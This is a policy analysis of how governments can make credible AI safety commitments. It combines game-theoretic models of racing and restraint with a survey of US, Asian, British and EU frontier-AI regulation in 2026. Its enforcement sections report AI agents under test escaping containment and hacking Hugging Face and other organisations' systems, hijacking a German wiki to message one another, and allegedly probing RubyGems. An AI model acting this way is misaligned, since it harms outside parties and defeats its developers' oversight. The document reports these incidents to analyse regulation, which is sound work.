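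If the preliminary round has a tenth of the stakes, a cheat will restrain in it too, because it gives up very little and gets a chance to exploit a trusting partner later. Pretending is worth 3.36 on average, compared with 2.32 for racing at once. If the preliminary round has four-fifths of the stakes, a cheat does slightly better by racing immediately (4.56 against 4.48), while an honest government still prefers restraint (4.08 against 3.92). With these payoffs, the signal works only if the first step carries between three-quarters and all of the stakes of the second. Other payoffs would give a different range, but B will not learn much from a gesture if a cheat gives up almost nothing by making it.

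Weak enforcement can make an honest A look like a cheat, because A's government may promise a first step that its companies then ignore. A does better to signal with a step the government can take itself, such as funding inspectors or giving its regulator the power to stop a release. These steps also raise c. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022), in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, argue that leaders' domestic choices can shape their reputations abroad, perhaps as much as their past foreign policy does. Foreign governments might judge a country's leaders by its AI regulator's budget in the same way, but this is an inference from that argument.

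In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation and then try to expand it into international coordination. Moving first can help in the game. Suppose B restrains openly and A, if it is willing and able, responds in kind. B can no longer gain by racing against a restrained A, because A would see it and race too. B now compares an expected payoff of 4p from restraint with 2 from racing, so the threshold for restraint falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If A mistakes B's restraint for racing one time in ten, the threshold rises to about 0.56. At p = 0.63, B would restrain in either case, but only if it can show that its laboratories have slowed down and A cannot gain a decisive lead before B reacts.

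### When racing alone pays most

The argument so far assumes that an honest government prefers shared restraint to winning alone. If racing alone is worth 5 to B as well, B's expected payoff from racing is 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p it expects from restraint at every value of p. B will therefore race even if it is certain that A will comply, and a better regulator in A would only make A easier to exploit. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which greater confidence in the other side's compliance cannot solve in a single round.

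Researchers disagree about which game governments are playing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Any state that pauses alone becomes less secure, so all of them cut safety to the minimum. But this result depends largely on the formula having no term for a catastrophe that would hurt both sides.

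Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include the harm from losing control in a model of a race to superintelligence, assuming that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If states see that harm as small compared with the winner's advantage, racing is the only stable outcome, especially when they are almost level. As the perceived harm rises, the outcome can depend on trust, and when it is very high, each state pauses whatever the other does. In another case, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues think that the room for a moratorium is limited at present but growing, citing expert warnings and opinion polls. Polls are fairly weak evidence of how a government would weigh the harm against the advantage in a crisis.

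Gan values shared restraint at 2.5 for each country and racing alone at 3.2, assuming a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if only one country races. On these payoffs, racing alone would be worth less than restraint if that chance rose above 34 per cent and the other inputs stayed the same. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous it would be for one country to race alone and win.

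Repeating the game can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A is fully reliable but will race forever if B cheats once. B can cheat and get 5 now and 2 in every later round, or restrain itself and get 4 in every round. It should restrain itself if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before, an undemanding condition.

Weak enforcement makes cooperation harder to sustain. If B responds to the first breach by racing forever, cooperation with a willing partner will last only about three rounds on average if the partner's c is 0.7, compared with about twenty if it is 0.95. B could forgive some breaches, but a cheat would take advantage of that. A decisive first-mover advantage causes a more basic problem, because if one successful breach lets a country dominate its rival permanently, the rival has no later round in which to punish it.

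Early warning can work within a single round, before a lead becomes decisive. If A catches B racing in time with probability d and cuts B's payoff from 5 to 2, cheating is worth 5 − 3d to B on average, which is less than the 4 from restraint once d exceeds 1/3. With different payoffs, Gan finds that a detection chance of about 32 per cent is enough to deter a secret advance. At that level about two in three attempts would still succeed, so a government that wants to prevent breaches, not just make them worse than restraint on average, needs much better monitoring.

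Deterrence also works only on those who can choose. It may persuade a government not to cheat, or to spend more on its regulator, but it cannot directly stop a company that the government does not control. Suppose each country has a 50 per cent chance of catching the other in time. With the payoff of 5, restraint is better for B only if p exceeds 2/3, the same threshold as in the original game without verification. Monitoring has removed the dilemma, but B's choice still depends on A's enforcement.

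The design of an agreement affects how tempting it is to break. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes comparing agreements by how much the first country to defect improves its chance of winning the race. The balance between the parties also affects the temptation. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

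If rivals cannot agree on restraint, they might still agree to warn each other. Daley considers a deal where the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and allow some monitoring, but accept no limit on capability. He thinks this plausible if both expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. If a lead could be decisive, the laggard might welcome warnings, but the leader would have no reason to give them. Companies would still have to declare their runs, so the regulator still matters, though if a missed declaration hides a lead small enough to close, the other side may lose only a warning.

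## Incomplete legislation: the United States, Japan, South Korea and Britain

A government can sincerely promise to keep AI development safe and still have no law that makes its companies comply. Its legislation is incomplete if a company could break the country's commitment without lasting legal consequences. This can happen because legislators have passed no rule on the subject or a rule without penalties, because the government has suspended the penalties, or because the rule binds companies today but rests on a decision that the next government can easily undo.

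| Fault | Main case | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Britain, and the United States at federal level | Public bodies test the models that companies choose to submit |
| No penalties | Japan | The AI Promotion Act asks companies to cooperate |
| Suspended penalties | South Korea | The AI Basic Act is in force, but its fines are on hold |
| Easily undone | United States, executive orders | A reporting duty from 2023 lasted less than 15 months |

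In the game between countries A and B, each fault lowers c, the chance that a willing government can hold its companies to the rule. A reversible rule is the hardest to judge, because c may be high now and fall sharply after an election. Suppose B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance each year that A will revoke its rule. The chance that the rule survives four years is then 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Even if A is certainly sincere and its companies obey every rule in force, that is just under the two-thirds B needed for restraint to be worthwhile.

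### What Washington can require

No federal statute requires an American company to test a frontier model, publish a safety framework or report a dangerous incident. The government came closest on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, when President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the Commerce Department. He issued the order under the Defense Production Act without a vote in Congress, so President Trump could revoke it without one on his first day back in office (Lewis Brisbois, *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, 2026).

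Trump set the current policy on 2 June 2026 by signing the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. This part of the order does not authorize a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

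The 30 days are therefore a maximum, and a company can offer one day or none. An earlier version allowed 90, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The benchmark also covers only cyberattacks, so a model that could help to build a biological weapon might never qualify. The order is still a change of direction. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Taft, describes it as the first to give the federal government a role in proactively assessing the security capabilities of advanced AI, after earlier Trump orders that mostly concerned deregulation and state laws.

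The Commerce Department has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the accounting firm EY, the administration announced on 5 May 2026 that several leading developers had voluntarily agreed to give CAISI access to models before release. CAISI has no power to demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone. The June order did not change this, and it let the NSA decide which models to cover, in consultation with Commerce. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order gives no details of safety testing.

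Federal criminal law covers some of the harm. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the main hacking statute punishes intentional or knowing conduct, so it applies more readily to a criminal who misuses a model than to a developer whose model accidentally escapes from a test.

Foreign governments also know very little about the federal tests. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalized the voluntary framework, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, found that it had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There are good reasons to classify a test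 that would show an attacker what a model can do, but less reason to hide whether companies have agreed to take it, which is what another government most needs to know. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects on similar grounds to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent committee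 of its board receive all the reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it made self-regulation Washington's response to a series of safety failures in which models under test had broken into outside computer systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

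### Bills in Congress and the fight over state law

Congress has considered stronger rules, but usually in exchange for overriding state laws. A June 2026 House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would write existing federal programmes into law and suspend certain state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

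A Senate draft went much further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The Bletchley and Seoul promises include no power to block a release, so a foreign government would probably be better off with the Senate draft than with the state laws it replaced. It would be worse off under the House draft if that draft suspended California's safety law and put only voluntary programmes in its place.

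Neither draft has become law, and the new Congress may start again. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible. Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

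The administration has meanwhile challenged state laws in court. An order from December 2025 set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, and the department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). A president cannot override a state law without Congress or a court, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. We can infer fairly little from the Colorado case about laws on catastrophic risk, which impose different duties.

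### How California's SB 53 works

The most important American law on frontier models is a state law, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, an imperfect measure. Its heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

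A large developer must first write and publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what it will do when a model reaches them, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects the model from theft. It must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several listed dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control.

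The company must then follow its own framework. This is the biggest advance on the Seoul pledges, under which a company could publish a plan and ignore it without legal consequences. The company can still change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. It can black out trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

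Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model to get round its developer's controls counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A model's break-in to another company's computers might therefore fall outside the definition if nobody was hurt.

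A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For the smallest company in this group, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so the fine alone would hardly stop a firm that stood to gain from an early release. The law also protects employees who report dangers. This may matter more than the fine, because the regulator otherwise depends heavily on what companies tell it.

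Governments face what Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, calls an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may lock in bad rules, and waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 responds by letting companies design their own precautions but making them disclose the evidence, so that legislators can write better rules later. Ziosi accepts that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and fuller reporting of serious incidents. A foreign government might add that a law intended to collect evidence about risk is a weak basis for a promise to prevent it.

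### Enforcement so far

Enforcement began with outside complaints. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 by releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This is only an allegation, but it illustrates how outsiders can check a company's commitments. The watchdog could compare OpenAI's promise with its published documents because the law required the company to post both on its website, and a foreign embassy could do the same.

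California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had by then opened a formal investigation into an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. At the end of September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). CAISI has no power to issue such subpoenas. Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta's team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic.

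In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) also mentions deceptive safety claims. A victory would show that an American authority can take a leading developer to court over how it tests its models, but not necessarily that SB 53 works, because a state can sue over nuisance and deception under much older laws. The suit should still raise a foreign government's estimate of c somewhat, though the state acted only after the incidents and a lawsuit may take years.

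Ziosi credits California's SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Under the version she agreed with legislators, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. An office within the state's financial regulator, which has long experience of supervising large companies, will oversee compliance.

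### Can a state law support a national promise?

California is a better place than most to regulate frontier AI, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. Since January 2026, the state has been able to make these companies publish and follow a safety plan under SB 53. A federal government could cite the law when promising other countries that American developers would manage catastrophic risks.

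But the federal government would be promising something it does not control. California's legislature can amend SB 53 and its Attorney General can decline to sue, and neither has made a commitment to a foreign state. The president cannot easily order them to cooperate, as a death penalty case from Texas shows. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had breached a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexican prisoners that they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush directed state courts to carry out the judgment. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that he lacked the power to do so without Congress, and Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, that August. This was involuntary defection in Putnam's sense, since the president tried to comply and a state prevented him.

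A president who wants less regulation has more options. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Second World War, because the law interfered with the president's diplomacy. SB 53 regulates companies' safety practices and is not aimed at any foreign country, so it should be harder to challenge on that ground. Congress could override SB 53 by statute.

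Another difficulty is that a foreign regulator could read OpenAI's published framework and still learn of a serious incident only from the news. Incident reports go to California's emergency services agency and are exempt from the state's public records law. The agency may share them with the federal government, but SB 53 does not provide for sharing them with other countries.

State law is therefore useful evidence of how companies are likely to behave, but it only weakly guarantees that behavior. The guarantee would be much stronger if Congress adopted the same duties as a national minimum and let states enforce them.

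### When the law discourages restraint

Existing law can also make a safety commitment harder to keep. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

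American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. If rival companies agree to delay their products, customers may get worse products or pay more for them, whatever the companies' motive. The subscribers have to prove an agreement existed, and several executives saying similar things in public is weak evidence of one. But the fear of a lawsuit can discourage companies even if the subscribers lose. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

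Eleven days after the suit, both companies signed the White House accord, under which the signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. The president's approval protects them less than they might think. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that government officials had known of it and tacitly approved. An agreement on how to test models is much easier to defend than one on prices. An agreement to withhold models, which the Seoul pledges might require in a dangerous case, falls between the two.

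A statute would largely solve the antitrust problem. If Congress required every developer to pause at a certain level of risk, a company that paused would be obeying the law instead of colluding with its rivals. An antitrust exemption would also work but has less support. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. The lack of a federal rule weakens the American promise because companies do not have to show restraint and take a legal risk if they agree on it among themselves.

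### Japan, South Korea and Britain

Japan chose not to include penalties in its national AI law. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, set up a headquarters under the prime minister to plan AI policy. Companies are expected to cooperate with the government's measures. If someone uses AI in a way that violates people's rights, the government can investigate and give guidance, but the act contains no fine for companies that ignore that guidance.

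Japanese companies have long followed official guidance, partly because they expect to need the same ministry's goodwill later, so c may be fairly high for them even without penalties. An American developer that sells in Japan has less reason to worry about a ministry's displeasure, and foreign companies build most of the frontier models that Japanese people use. Japan can enforce other laws against these companies, such as privacy law, but its promise on frontier safety depends mainly on what they would have done anyway.

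South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of models above a compute threshold to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to have a system for responding to incidents. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A developer that neglects these safety duties can be fined only if it then disobeys an order to correct the problem. The government also said it would impose no fines for at least a year, to give companies time to adjust.

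The EU has also postponed some of its own rules. Foreign governments should watch whether South Korea's suspension of fines ends. If the ministry begins to impose fines in 2027, the grace period will have been the kind of delay that Chayes and Chayes would excuse. Repeated extensions would look more like a decision not to enforce. Either way, the fines are too small to affect a large developer's plans, so the ministry's power to order corrections probably matters more for frontier safety than the fines that back it.

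Britain still has no statute on frontier AI. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. The new government repeated the plan that July, but it has not become law. Britain relies instead on its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The institute is part of a government department and has no legal power to demand access to a model or to stop its release.

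Developers were reportedly slow to provide access at first, but in late 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, both carried out before release. This shows only that companies have agreed to testing when asked, and Britain could do little if one refused. A British statute would have some reach because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American.

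### Is voluntary testing faster than law?

Defenders of the British and American approach argue that a voluntary system can start sooner and adapt more quickly. They are right that it can start sooner. The White House finished its testing framework 62 days after the June order, while California took almost two years to go from its first frontier safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, to a law in force. By then the models had changed, and a test written into the first bill would have been out of date. Companies may also share more with scientists who cannot fine them. Taft suggests that taking part in the federal framework could become an industry norm, and refusing would then attract attention.

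Voluntary disclosure has also revealed safety incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents. Basu, however, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A company that discloses an incident may still have missed a chance to prevent it.

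Voluntary testing is hard for a foreign government to rely on because the companies decide which models to submit. If there were five frontier developers and four always volunteered for testing, the fifth might be staying away because it expected a bad result. A company might also volunteer only while it has little to lose from testing, like the patient cheat in the game, so a good record of voluntary testing is weak evidence that the next dangerous model will be tested.

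Speed and legal force are also easier to combine than the argument assumes. A legislature could require developers to give a testing body access to their models before release, and let that body choose and update the tests. The law would then rarely need to change. Britain could give this role to its existing institute, and Congress could give it to CAISI, though both bodies would need enough staff to test every model on time.

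### What other governments have said

No foreign official, or analyst describing one government's view, appears to have said publicly that the missing American statute, Japan's lack of penalties, South Korea's grace period or Britain's missing bill changed a government's view of that country's AI promises. The nearest statement is Smith's suggestion that the American midterms could bring closer ties to Europe as well as a federal standard and tougher oversight. That is a forecast about relations in general, and it does not show that the lack of a standard has reduced trust in the United States.

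This silence is hard to interpret because allies rarely criticise one another's regulators in public, and intelligence agencies do not publish their assessments. Foreign governments may also have expected so little from promises with no legal force that an incomplete law did not change their minds. Better evidence would come from a negotiation in which one government refused to restrain its own companies until another had passed a law, as Germany might have done over American oil prices in 1978.

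## Limited regulatory capacity: the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, which has no equivalent in the United States, binds developers that offer frontier models in any of the 27 member states. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. But Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating the models had only 36 staff. A foreign government that wants to rely on the act has to judge whether such a small unit can make OpenAI or DeepSeek comply.

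### The five parts of enforcement capacity

A regulator needs legal powers, information, skilled staff, penalties and reach over foreign companies. It can be strong in some of these and weak in others, so it makes sense to measure each separately.

| Part | How to measure it | The EU in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Steps the regulator can take without the company's consent | Can demand documents, test models and order a recall |
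| Information | Share of serious incidents that companies report, and how quickly | OpenAI reported one major incident but not another |
| Skilled staff | Technical staff per frontier developer, and unfilled posts | 36 in the evaluation unit in July, with 38 more people due to join the office |
| Penalties | Largest fine as a share of turnover, and fines actually imposed | Up to 3 per cent of turnover; no known fine |
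| Reach | Share of frontier developers that stand to lose something by disobeying | Covers models on sale in Europe, but hardly any that a company keeps in-house abroad |

The number of technical staff at a regulator is more informative than the total headcount, because an office staffed only by lawyers cannot test a model. A company will weigh the largest possible fine by the chance of having to pay it, so the regulator's record of imposing fines is as important as the maximum. A regulator's reach over a company depends on what the company has in the jurisdiction, such as customers, offices or bank accounts.

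Information is the hardest part to measure, because a regulator cannot count incidents it never heard about. It can make a rough estimate of the reporting rate from incidents that outsiders uncover. If researchers, victims and journalists uncover ten incidents and companies had already reported six of them, the estimated rate is about 60 per cent. The true rate is probably lower, since companies have most reason to report incidents that outsiders are likely to notice.

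Strength in one part of enforcement capacity does little to make up for a serious weakness in another. A large fine will not deter a company that expects the regulator never to learn of the breach. A foreign government estimating c, the chance that a willing government can hold its companies to the rule, should therefore give the most weight to the weakest part.

### Who examines frontier models

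Most governments with an interest in frontier models now have a body that examines them, but few have given that body both experts and legal powers.

| Body | Staff | Money | Can it insist on examining a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Office | More than 140, over 40 of them on safety (June 2026) | €46.5 million to set up the office (2024) | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Britain: AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | £66 million a year (2025) | No |
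| United States: CAISI | – | Up to $10 million (fiscal year 2024) | No |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Target of about 200 (December 2025) | – | No |
| China: Cyberspace Administration | – | – | Yes, before a public launch (since 2023) |

The dashes mark gaps in the public record, and the other figures come from different years and count different things. The EU's funding, for example, was for an office that also promotes AI innovation. Still, Britain has probably hired more people who can test a model than the EU has, although its institute depends on companies' consent. China's internet regulator has powers over services offered to the public but publishes little about the staff who exercise those powers.

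The EU has struggled to recruit staff for its AI Office. In 2025 Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described an office with more than 125 staff and well over 100 responsibilities. It had hired 27 technology specialists but had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. The Commission has since given the adviser's post to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. By June 2026 the safety unit had grown to more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan's figure of 36, from late July, may be a different count of much the same group. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies.

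Even with those recruits, the office will have fewer people working on frontier models than the Commission wanted for enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission's target for that law was 202 full-time staff by the end of 2025 (Virkkunen, 2025, *Answer for question E-001868/25*).

### What the AI Office can demand, inspect, restrict and fine

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as unfair social scoring, took effect in February 2025. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. For the first year, the Commission could ask companies about these duties but could not compel an answer.

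The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological attacks, loss of control and cyber offences among the risks.

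Companies can show that they comply with the act by signing a code of practice, as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, so it must prove its compliance another way.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to go through four steps with a company:

1. Demand documents and information.
2. Evaluate a model itself, or through outside experts, and require access to it. The office can do this when the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk.
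3. Order the company to comply or to reduce a serious risk, or make it restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The act reserves its larger fines, of up to 7 per cent, for banned practices. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, California's threshold for a large developer, the European maximum is more than fifteen times California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The gap is far wider for the largest companies.

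Developers do not need the AI Office's approval before they release a model, so the office has to notice a problem and then act on it. It also prefers to start gently. The European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance, and it had been holding them for a year before its powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's choices in its first months of enforcement will affect whether developers take the code of practice seriously or treat it as optional.

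### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in

Three weeks before the AI Office gained these powers, models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and OpenAI did not notice it for days, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports.

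Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI publicly identified the models as its own on 21 July, at least five days after Hugging Face and the police learned of the attack.

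Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to a Chinese business news report (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). On 31 July, however, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three other organisations, had each informed them privately before going public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

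Both accounts could be largely true. The AI Office treats much of what companies tell it as confidential, so a member of parliament could easily learn of an incident from a blog post when the office already knew. Benifei may also have spoken before the officials did. The officials did not say how much notice OpenAI had given, and if it was only a few hours, his complaint was fair in substance. Either way, the episode is discouraging for foreign governments, because an embassy in Brussels had little chance of finding out that the regulator had been told if one of the law's architects did not know.

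It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the German think tank cep, argues that the reporting duty may not have applied, because the affected model was unreleased and the test was internal. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, points out that another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

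That seems the better reading of the case, and it exposes a serious gap. If every model involved had been unreleased, OpenAI would have had a good argument for keeping quiet. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes a supposedly closed test. By September, lawmakers and lawyers were debating whether to change the act.

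Even with a thousand engineers in July, the AI Office would have depended on OpenAI or Hugging Face to tell it about the break-in. After the incident, OpenAI halted development and testing of its advanced models for two weeks and tightened its monitoring, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). No regulator appears to have ordered the halt.

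### The first demands

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Each was titled "Simple request for information". In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, found the requests less simple than their title suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties.

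Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received EU requests for information. Probably only a minority had to answer questions about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had asked some of the most advanced developers about security, and that the figure of more than 30 was for questions about copyright. She left out some developers because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

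The Commission asked well-chosen safety questions: how developers would stop a person or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. If a company ignores the request, the Commission will send another and can then fine the company for not answering. This lets a small office make a company assemble the evidence itself.

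The Commission followed up with warnings on 11 September, when its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

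On the same day, independent researchers disclosed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the incident (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. The act requires a report "without undue delay" but is vague about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported, so OpenAI may have broken the law or may have read it narrowly.

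Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to send messages to one another. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quoted a Commission spokesman confirming that it had. The spokesman would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the code of practice's deadlines, which are five days for some kinds of incident and 15 for others.

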